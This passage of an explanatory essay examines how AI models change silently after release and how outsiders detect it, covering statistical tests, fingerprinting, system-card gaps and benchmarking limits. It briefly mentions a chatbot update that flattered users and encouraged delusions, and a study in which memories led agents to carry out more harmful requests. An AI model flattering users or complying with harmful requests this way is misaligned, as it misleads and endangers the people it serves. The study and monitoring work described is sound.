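Employees are supposed to catch bugs that tests miss, but they can do this only if they use the same version of a product as customers. Many Anthropic staff were using versions of Claude Code meant for trying out new features. Anthropic says that an internal experiment with message queues made the forgetting bug harder to reproduce, and that a separate change in how the program displays Claude's thinking suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public versions. The bug had also passed several human and automated code reviews. Anthropic has since committed to having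 more of its staff use the exact public version and to running a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

Average scores hide faults that affect only some requests. Suppose a model normally completes 90 per cent of tasks, but only 60 per cent on a faulty server that receives 0.8 per cent of requests. The overall rate falls by about a quarter of a percentage point. On a test of 1,000 tasks, chance alone commonly moves the score by about a point, so the vendor would not notice the drop. If the faulty server received 16 per cent of requests, the rate would fall by almost five points, which the test should detect if its requests are routed in the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic responded to the routing fault by running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

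Privacy protections also slowed Anthropic down, because its engineers have limited access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback and could not simply read the bad answers. The protections are still worthwhile, and few users would want the company to drop them.

### What users catch and what they cannot

Users can catch faults that the vendor missed. They noticed the flattery within two days and Grok's behaviour within hours, and Anthropic credits user reports with leading it to the faults in Claude. Hundreds of millions of people also try far more things than a test team could. For sudden, striking changes in a chatbot that people read closely, this is a good argument for releasing quickly and watching the response.

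Relying on user complaints works less well for problems that take longer to identify. Anthropic began misrouting requests to Claude on 5 August and corrected the routing on 4 September. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a change it had made to its servers that day. Users could report that something was wrong, but not which of a dozen recent changes had caused it.

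People are also unlikely to complain about a change they enjoy. The users in OpenAI's trial preferred the flattering model, and the loudest protests came only after the wider release, when the praise became absurd. The late March version also flattered people, but less blatantly, and it remained in use. Somebody whose chatbot encourages a delusion may be especially unlikely to report it as a fault. The earliest signs Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe were emails in March from people delighted that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Similarly, someone who asks for dangerous instructions and gets them because of a weakened safeguard has no reason to object.

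Individual users may miss other changes because they have nothing to compare their results with. If a model that screens job applications begins to reject slightly more people over 50, each rejected applicant sees only one rejection, and each recruiter sees a plausible shortlist. Only someone who counts the results before and after the update could find the shift. A patient who asks about a drug interaction may also be unable to tell that the answer has become worse, because she does not know the correct answer.

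Often nobody reads the model's output. One Claude Code user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with the model can see a drop in quality and correct it, but in an automated pipeline the drop stays "silent until 3 tasks downstream". By then the bad output may have reached a database or a customer's bill, and whoever finds the error will probably look for its cause in the wrong place.

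Nobody can tell from the recorded incidents how common such changes are, because the record includes only the changes that somebody noticed. These tend to involve chatbots and programming tools, which have many attentive users who quickly post examples online. A similar change in a model that sorts insurance claims overnight is less likely to be noticed, because the model has no such users.

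## Detecting a changed model from the outside

An outsider can look for changes without waiting for user complaints by giving a model the same prompts at different times and comparing the answers. The best-known early example is Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), and the dispute over its results shows some of the ways such comparisons can go wrong.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

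Chen and colleagues put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The tasks included programming, answering medical exam questions and deciding whether a number is prime. For the prime-number task, they used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent in June, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

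The June version of GPT-4 had mostly stopped writing out steps. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four, and it called almost every number composite. The March version had scored only 59.6 per cent without the instruction to think step by step, so the missing steps probably explain much of the fall in accuracy.

The first version of the paper had reported a much larger drop in accuracy, from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, a figure that Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeated. But the paper's test had used only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks and one that always answered "composite" would get none. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed this and tried 500 composite numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they reported that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime"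 and the June version almost always answered "composite". In their view, neither version was really checking the numbers. The March version would list the possible factors and then state, without dividing, that none of them worked.

The March version scored 84 per cent on the balanced test in the revised paper, which is better than guessing would achieve. The choice of composites probably explains this. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95 per cent of composites have such a factor and more than half are even. The March version could spot many of these easy cases, and correctly rejected 16,450, for example, because the number is even. So the June version does seem to have stopped using a modest skill, but the first paper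 had greatly exaggerated the loss.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do with the right prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does with a given prompt. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in its first, very expensive round of training, and vendors then regularly adjust its behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning. In the programming tests, the June version of GPT-4 tended to put extra text around its code. The first paper counted such answers as failures because they would not run as written, and did not check whether the code itself was correct. The model's ability to program may not have changed, but a deployer whose software ran the answers directly would still have had a broken product.

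OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots, and the researchers requested each by name, so the differences they found were not evidence of a silent update. It is harder to tell whether a single snapshot has changed. The model picks its words partly at random, so a customer who requests the same snapshot on two dates will get different answers even if the model hasn't changed, and she needs to know whether they differ by more than chance. A test on prime numbers could also miss a change that affected only the model's tone.

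### Comparing two sets of answers

Researchers now usually treat the problem as a test of whether two output distributions are equal. Let P be the distribution of answers from a reference system and Q the distribution from the API under test. The reference can be a copy of an open model that the tester runs herself, or the same API a month earlier. She starts from the hypothesis that P = Q and checks whether her samples make it implausible. The test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags a system that has not changed, and its power is how often it catches one that has.

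In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied this idea to the text that a model writes. They measure how similar answers are, because a long answer almost never occurs twice and counting how often each one occurs therefore fails. For two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or fragment of a word) or character. If P = Q, an answer from the API should resemble a reference answer as much as two reference answers resemble each other.

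Suppose two reference answers agree on average in 12 of 50 positions, two API answers in 14, and a reference answer and an API answer in 10. The test adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third, which gives 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. For an unchanged system, the result would be close to zero. The tester can measure how far chance moves it from zero by comparing repeated samples from the reference with one another.

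In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia in five languages. With ten answers per passage and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting compressed models and models with a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider identify its own text. It was much less likely to detect a mild reduction in numerical precision.

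They then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models commercially in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is one model served by one host. Because hosts commonly run models at half precision, Gao and colleagues flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the half-precision weights. Even so, 11 of the 31 failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure and Together AI passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose in the paper that Liang co-founded Together AI, and they state that no provider saw the results before publication.

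Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But a different distribution does not always perform worse. On a programming test, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the gap between their scores.

Each audit cost less than a dollar, but a customer who wants to know when a model changes has to keep checking. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, sampling one endpoint every hour for this test would cost about $146 a year.

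### One letter an hour

A much cheaper method uses the log-probabilities that some APIs return along with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely next tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69, and more likely tokens have values closer to zero. Log-probabilities show how close in probability the alternatives were to the token the model picked, which the text alone does not show.

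In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the API the one-letter prompt "x" and ask for one token, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. These values vary slightly between requests even when nobody has changed anything, because the host processes many customers' requests together and the size of the batch affects how the chips round their calculations. Successive requests may also go to different chips. The researchers therefore repeat the request and calculate each token's mean log-probability, then do the same later and compare the means.

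Their statistic, S, is the average absolute difference between the means:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of tokens, aᵢ is the mean log-probability of token i in the first set of replies, and bᵢ is the same mean in the second set. An invented example with three tokens shows how it works.

| First token of the reply | Mean before | Mean after | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
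| Hello | −1.20 | −1.50 | 0.30 |
| It | −2.10 | −1.60 | 0.50 |
| The | −3.00 | −3.40 | 0.40 |

The differences add up to 1.20, and dividing by three gives S = 0.40. A rise in one token's probability usually comes with a fall in another's, so without absolute values the two would partly cancel. An API returns only the top few tokens, so some replies may omit a token. The researchers then assign that token the lowest value in the reply, since its actual value was no higher.

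They use a permutation test to find out whether 0.40 is more than noise. Suppose the tester has ten replies from Monday and ten from Friday. She divides all 20 at random into two groups of ten and calculates S again, and she does this a thousand times. If the model did not change during the week, the split by day is as arbitrary as the random ones, so its S should be typical of theirs. If only four of the thousand random splits give 0.40 or more, the p-value is 0.004 and she has good reason to believe that something changed. If 300 of them do, the p-value is 0.3 and the test gives her no good reason to believe that the model changed.

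A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because fine-tuning and compression usually alter nearly all of a model's weights, which shifts its reply to almost any prompt at least slightly. Longer prompts improved the researchers' results by only about 1 per cent.

One study compared three methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Some versions had been trained a little further, others had random noise added to their weights, and the rest had some of their weights deleted. Each method's score was the probability that it gives a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions 0.878 and Model Equality Testing 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling would cost $0.14 a year with log-probability tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with Model Equality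 Testing.

The margins of error for the log-probabilities and the algebra questions overlap, so it is uncertain whether the new method is more accurate overall. It is far cheaper, however, and was better at finding small changes. It could reliably detect the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while Model Equality Testing could do so only when half the weights were deleted. All five models were small, with at most eight billion weights, and the researchers knew which ones they had altered.

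### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues next applied the method to real services, where they had no known answers to check its results against. They sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months.

Monitoring on this scale needs a very strict threshold. Hourly tests of 189 endpoints come to 4,536 tests a day. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, acceptable for a single test, would produce about 45 false alarms a day, making any real change hard to identify. The researchers therefore compared each day's replies with the previous day's and raised an alarm only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint and also greater than 1.0. The S of 0.40 in the example would not have triggered an alarm. S exceeds 1.0 only when the tokens' probabilities change by a typical factor of more than 2.7.

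This rule produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two were duplicates, because the same change appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for a model. The rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, but the true rate is probably higher, because the rule must have missed many smaller changes. The method detected a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, but that sensitivity does not carry over to a field study with such a high threshold.

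Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with published weights. Hosts don't have to run published weights unaltered, and they compete on price and speed, which gives them reasons to adjust how they run a model. This may surprise customers who expect these models to be the most stable because anyone can keep a copy of the original file. Fireworks AI had the highest rate, with nine suspected changes on 14 endpoints.

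The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the average rate, they would have expected about six, so OpenAI's API was probably more stable than most, at least for large changes. They did detect a change in GPT-4o on Azure, where Microsoft runs the model instead of OpenAI. They tested only APIs, so they have no results for ChatGPT.

In June and July 2025 the researchers had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. That is plausibly normal practice at a hosting company, but the researchers still could not say what any of the alarms meant.

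### Prompts with two likely answers

Most services don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found them on only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the reply.

One detection method relies on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, so its reply to most prompts is the same every time, and a small change in the weights makes no visible difference. But for a few prompts, called border inputs, the top two tokens are almost equally likely. The reply then varies between the two, and a tiny change in the weights can make the model pick the same one every time.

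Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens whose scores differ by d. At temperature T, it picks the higher-scoring token with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). If the scores are tied, each token has a probability of 50 per cent at any temperature. If an update then raises one score by 0.05, that token's probability rises to only 51.2 per cent at a temperature of 1, and a tester would need thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3 per cent, and a handful of replies would be enough. The researchers prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit if the top tokens are tied and vanishes if they are not.

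To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. If two tokens are exactly tied, three tries produce both 75 per cent of the time. She then records 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a reference, and sends each prompt three times a day from then on. If all five ties still hold, the chance that every prompt gives three identical replies on a given day is 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. That result would therefore be a strong sign of a change.

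The method scored 0.9 on a set of altered models similar to the earlier one, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing, scored 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers found border inputs on about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints.

They also monitored 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched a public record. On 29 January, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights. Together AI published the date and both names, so the update was not silent, although Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes it as silent "though with a public announcement". Within days, this test would have alerted a customer who had missed the notice.

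### What an alarm leaves unexplained

An alarm means that the replies have changed, but it doesn't show why. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a monitoring service they run that compares the replies to 800 short requests every few hours. When it flagged a model at the host Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that one of its machines had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware provider, so the customer had the same model on different chips. In November, the service also monitored one of Moonshot's Kimi models at several hosts. Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable, while DeepInfra's set off an alarm almost every time. DeepInfra could have set off these alarms without replacing the model, because replies can keep varying when a host spreads requests over a mixture of machines.

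Some alarms are almost certainly trivial. In the field study of log-probabilities, one endpoint at the host Chutes began returning different tokens with exactly the same probabilities as before. The researchers think somebody had made a superficial change to the tokenizer.

Other tests partly show what has changed. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features of the text, such as its emotional tone and the variety of its vocabulary, so an alarm points to something a person can recognise. Testing many features makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent features and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each, an unchanged model would fail at least one test 64 per cent of the time, so the tester has to set a stricter threshold for each feature.

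Fingerprinting goes further by comparing an endpoint's replies with those of known models. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) shows that one-word answers to requests such as naming a random number between 1 and 100 can tell models apart, because models differ in which numbers they give most often. Bruckner found that one company's flagship model, sold under its own brand, was statistically indistinguishable from an open Qwen model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fingerprinted 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84 per cent right through the official API but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. This is strong evidence that customers were not getting what they paid for, though Zhang and colleagues accept that a matching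 fingerprint supports a claim about which model is running but does not prove it.

A test for exact equality can flag an honest host as fraudulent, because hosts choose their own temperatures, default system prompts and repetition penalties. The test that Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* can audit a reseller with 250 requests for less than five cents, but for some models even minor configuration changes set it off. They say that a test of this kind cannot distinguish a substituted model from an added tool or another change in the surrounding software.

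Researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies tried to solve this in *API-TAIL* (2026) by setting the threshold high enough to tolerate 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. At that threshold, with 200 requests, their adaptation of Model Equality Testing never detected a host that answered 10 per cent of requests with a cheaper model. Their own method looks for individual replies that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write, after allowing for any shift common to all the replies. It detected the main substitutes between 33 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and settings. But under ordinary user settings, it never detected one version of Qwen's previous release when that version answered 10 per cent of requests in place of the current one.

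A test that detects no change is weak evidence that there was none, especially if a change would affect few requests. When Anthropic began misrouting requests for Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, the fault affected about 0.8 per cent of them. An outsider who sent 200 test requests would have expected only one or two to be misrouted. The choice of prompt also matters. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), the test flagged a heavily compressed copy of a small Qwen model in 42 per cent of its replies to one prompt but only 6 per cent of its replies to another, barely above the false alarm rate.

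Even when an alarm is correct and its cause is known, the customer still has to work out whether the change matters to her. A test that uses the letter "x" doesn't measure whether a model still summarises contracts properly. It makes sense to run the cheap test all the time and use its alarms to decide when to run an expensive one, such as a few hundred contracts whose correct summaries she already has. She should also run the expensive test occasionally without an alarm.

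### Where outside tests do not reach

Vendors have a good reason to withhold log-probabilities. Researchers have used them to work out part of a commercial model's internal structure, and a competitor could use them to help copy the model. Chauvin asks providers to return them at least for models well behind the frontier and for open models, which anyone can already download, because theft is not much of a threat in either case.

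Methods that use only a model's text output can also run into obstacles. Amazon's Bedrock service hides the reasoning that two of OpenAI's open models write before they answer, so a tester cannot see the first token. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests more expensive. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to hinder monitoring, and its own API still accepted one-token requests. A customer's contract may also restrict benchmarking or the publication of results.

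A dishonest provider could try to recognise the test, since a lone "x" that arrives every hour is easy to spot, and send it to the old model while customers get the new one. Testers can vary their prompts and mix them with ordinary requests, at some extra cost. A provider caught cheating would also suffer more than one that merely failed to announce an update. That risk is a fair deterrent for a large company, but it may not deter the resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied. Individuals who don't disclose their identity run 15 of the 17 services they identified, and four of the 17 have already closed.

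The biggest gap is that these tests mostly examine APIs, while many people use a model through an app. An API lets a tester set the temperature, send thousands of identical prompts and start each one without any history, but an app usually allows none of this. Hourly tests of Anthropic's API would have missed all three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026, because none of them affected the API. The forgetting bug also appeared only in sessions that a user resumed after a long break, so a tester who sends a single letter and never resumes a session would not have triggered it.

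## What a test of one version shows about the version in use

Outsiders can detect only some changes to a model, and seldom their cause, so most people rely on the tests that a vendor ran before release. Vendors publish the results in a system card, a report on how a model did in tests of safety and capability. Readers of a system card usually reason as follows:

1. Version V passed the safety test.
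2. The served system is V, or close enough to V.
3. People use it under conditions like those in the test.
4. So the served system is safe in the respect that the test measured.

People trust a medicine because pills like it were tested, and they trust an AI model on much the same grounds. But a developer can change a model that people already use, while a manufacturer cannot change the pills already in somebody's cupboard. Whether the tested version is close enough to the one in use also depends on the property in question. An update may leave a model's refusals to help with weapons intact and still alter its advice about drug doses.

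### Which version passed?

The first premise can fail before any update, because vendors often test several versions before release. The system card for o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024, covered at least two checkpoints (saved states of a model in training). According to *Scope of testing*, a copy of part of the card, OpenAI made "incremental" improvements after the near-final checkpoint, such as better instruction following, and decided that its earlier test results still applied. That may have been right, but a model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful ones better. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi complained that the card's tests were largely not run on o1, and that many test scores were too low to take seriously even for a weaker checkpoint.

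Test results can depend heavily on which checkpoint of a model is tested. Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The institute used the older one for its first evaluation. The newer one became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks, as McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues note in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Anyone who had read only the first evaluation would have underestimated the newer checkpoint, which had the same model name.

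Saying that a version "passed" its tests can also overstate how well it did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that this model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant, on tests of disallowed sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI released it anyway. It used separate safeguards in ChatGPT to limit the sexual content, and it had seen no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm in trials with users. These are reasonable grounds for a release, but the first makes safety depend on safeguards outside the model, which OpenAI can change separately.

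Sometimes the published result is wrong. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier test.

### No chain from the test to the service

Abraham and Bucknall examined the second premise in their Silent Updates Scorecard of August 2026, which has 29 questions about disclosure by nine vendors: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One rater answered the questions from public documents and ordinary API access, and saved a passage of evidence for each score. A second researcher checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not score the vendors independently, so another rater might have judged some borderline cases differently.

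The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI had the most points, 23. Cohere had the highest percentage, 62.9% compared with OpenAI's 62.2%, because the two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. Meta came last with 8 points.

Seven of the nine vendors, all but Mistral and DeepSeek, publish safety figures, and six compare the safety of successive versions. But only Anthropic identifies the tested model by a name that a customer can request, and no vendor lets outsiders verify that the system answering them is the one in the safety report. Abraham and Bucknall call this missing link between the tested system and the one in use a chain of custody, the term for records of who has handled a piece of evidence. They looked for a report that identifies the tested version, continued access to that version through the API, and enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests.

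The GPT-5 system card, for example, is forty pages long and gives scores for many categories of harmful content, but it doesn't specify which snapshot OpenAI tested. It refers to the tested models by names such as `gpt-5-thinking`, while a developer requests a snapshot such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. If an auditor repeats one of the tests on that snapshot and gets a worse score, she cannot tell whether the published score was too favourable, the system has changed, or she has tested a different model. She also doesn't know which version of its usage policies OpenAI expected the tested model to follow, because those policies apply to its whole service.

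OpenAI has since become more precise about dates. It states that its GPT-5.3 Instant results are for the version it shipped on 26 February 2026. In August 2026 it updated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in ChatGPT but kept the previous versions in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so each name referred to two models at once. In the system card, OpenAI called them the July and August versions. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists separate reports for October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Readers can match these dates with the release notes, but they still have to trust OpenAI about which version is running.

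Anthropic comes closer to a complete chain. It says it tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, but for some dangerous capabilities it reports the highest score from any of several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a cautious way to test, because if the most capable variant can't do something, the released one probably can't either. The score still doesn't measure the model that customers use. Anthropic's promise to keep a snapshot fixed also doesn't cover the router and safety classifiers, which may determine whether a harmful answer reaches anyone.

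Some models reach users through a hosting company, which can change the service. In 2025 Anthropic told customers that snapshots of its models with the same date were identical on all platforms. That assurance is useful for Claude's weights but does not cover other vendors' models. Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models, so a test of OpenAI's own API does not show how the Azure service behaves. The Azure service probably produces less harmful content. On four questions written for hosts, six of the seven hosts scored three points, and Fireworks AI scored two.

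An outsider who accepts the second premise is taking the vendor's word for it. Vendors may still be serving what they tested, and a vendor with a low score may keep excellent records in private.

### Contracts that restrict benchmarking

Outsiders could make up for some of this by repeating the tests themselves, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine vendors restrict benchmarking in their terms. Cohere explicitly forbids use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing products, which could plausibly cover benchmarking.

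Counting these five depends on a strict reading of their terms. A university that measures how often a model refuses harmful requests is not building a competitor, and researchers regularly publish tests of these vendors' models. But a vendor can close an account before discussing what the clause means. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on an API has more reason to be careful than OpenAI, which could easily do without that access. Hosts restrict testing too. Together AI, the most open of the seven about numerical precision, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

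Vendors have a legitimate worry, because a rival can collect thousands of a model's answers to train a copy, and its requests may look like a benchmark. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. They suggest that testers might have to disclose their methods and have no commercial purpose. The second condition would leave universities protected but could exclude companies that audit models for a fee, which may be the ones with enough staff to test regularly.

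### Six months after the test

Even if a vendor served exactly the tested version at launch, the second premise becomes less certain with time. Chauvin and colleagues detected an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year in their field study, which gives a rough idea of how fast. If changes occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt). At the study's average rate, that chance is e^(−0.86 × 0.5) = e^(−0.43), or about 65 per cent, for six months and 42 per cent for a year.

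The chance varies widely by provider:

| Provider | Detected changes per endpoint per year | Chance of no detected change in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 2.2 | 33% |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 39% |
| Azure | 1.3 | 52% |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 67% |
| xAI | 0.4 | 82% |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 100% |

Azure's rate is based on only two changes and xAI's on only one. OpenAI's 100 per cent is also too high to take literally. The researchers found no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observing its endpoints, but they would have had a 5 per cent chance of finding none even if the true rate were 0.43 changes a year. At that rate, the chance of no change in six months would be about 80 per cent.

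These figures leave out the small changes that the study missed, and include some changes that may not affect safety, such as a move to different chips. The 65 per cent therefore describes how stable an average API's answers are, not the probability that a safety result still holds.

### The same weights with more help

The third premise can fail even if nobody changes the weights, because a model can often do more with better tools, a memory, more computation or better software around it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed the early evidence in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. For most of the techniques, they estimated that a vendor would need more than five times as much training computation to get the same improvement without them. Some of the techniques involved fine-tuning, which changes the weights, though it typically cost less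 than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

Later studies keep the weights fixed, and their results are more mixed. McFadyen and colleagues gave models far larger token budgets than published tests usually allow, and let them submit many answers to each task. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from one million to ten million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, increasing it from 64,000 to five million tokens added 11.9 points. On HealthBench and a programming test, SWE-Bench Pro, larger budgets added only about 0.3 points. All ten models tested on a set of hacking exercises were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

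A low score on a small budget is therefore poor evidence that a model can't hack, though it may be good evidence about its medical advice. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems, and it varied a lot between models. A model also got credit if any of its answers was right, but a user who can't tell which answer is right would benefit less.

A new tool can change what a test measures. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) asked models to repair real faults in public software. With web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the existing repair from GitHub in 71 per cent of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the internet so that the models had to work out the repair themselves. A test without web access would be a poor measure of what a model can do once a vendor connects it to the web.

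Liu and Han were mainly interested in the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, connects its tools and shortens the conversation when it gets too long. Some comparisons suggest that the harness matters a lot. In *SpatialBench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4, 48.1 or 61.7 per cent on biology data analysis, depending on the harness. The best result came from the researchers' own harness, which may have suited their test. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same model scored 45.9 per cent in a standard harness and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

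Most such comparisons use a single run, so part of the difference may be chance. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of tasks, and so did repeating a run in the same harness. The exceptions included the harness OpenCode, which scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one Qwen model, but 14 points above one of them with a DeepSeek model.

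Harnesses may also matter less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that one elaborate harness beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Newer harnesses also don't reliably do better than older ones. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the programming tool Qwen Code with one fixed model. The share of faults repaired did not improve significantly, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. For ordinary programming, an old result will therefore often still hold when the harness changes, but an evaluator can't know in advance which combinations of model and harness will be exceptions.

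Memory is harder to test before release because it grows with use. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), who work for a company that makes a memory system, tested the system on 97 simulated banking tasks. After each failed attempt, the model received the correct solution and wrote a lesson for itself. This raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent and Mistral Large's to 2.6 times its starting level. Each task came up four times, so the models were partly remembering solutions they had already seen. That is useful in a bank, where the same problems recur, but it makes the gains weaker evidence that the models became better at new problems.

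A memory can make a model less safe even if everything in it is harmless. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models build up memories from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful requests. On a web browsing test, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 17 per cent without a memory to 23 per cent with one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o. The memories mostly described ways to complete a task, and apparently made the models more inclined to act than to refuse. In a related experiment, equally long instructions without memories left both models' rates almost unchanged, so the length of the text was not the cause. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but made the models refuse more harmless requests.

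Vendors allow for some of these differences. For the August versions of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which covers most use, and its capability tests at the highest. Each choice makes sense, but together they leave it uncertain how safely the model answers at the highest setting. In September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model, to the GPT-6 Astra card. This is good practice, because a model that works all day for one person may face situations that never come up in a short chat.

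### How many prompts a retest needs

The obvious remedy for an old test is to run it again, but rare failures require very large tests. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 0.1 per cent of prompts and an update raises this to 0.3 per cent. A service that answers a million prompts a day would then give 3,000 harmful answers a day instead of 1,000. An evaluator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of prompts she needs for each version is approximately

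n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.003, n is about 7,800. She should expect roughly 8 harmful answers from the old version and 23 from the new one. If she used only 500 prompts, the new version would have a 22 per cent chance of giving no harmful answers at all, and might look perfectly safe.

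Vendors need fewer prompts if they choose difficult ones. OpenAI built the main safety test for GPT-5.3 Instant around cases that its earlier models had handled badly. If difficult prompts raised both versions' rates of harmful answers twentyfold, to 2 and 6 per cent, about 370 prompts per version would be enough. But, as OpenAI warns, the scores would no longer measure how often ordinary users get a harmful answer.

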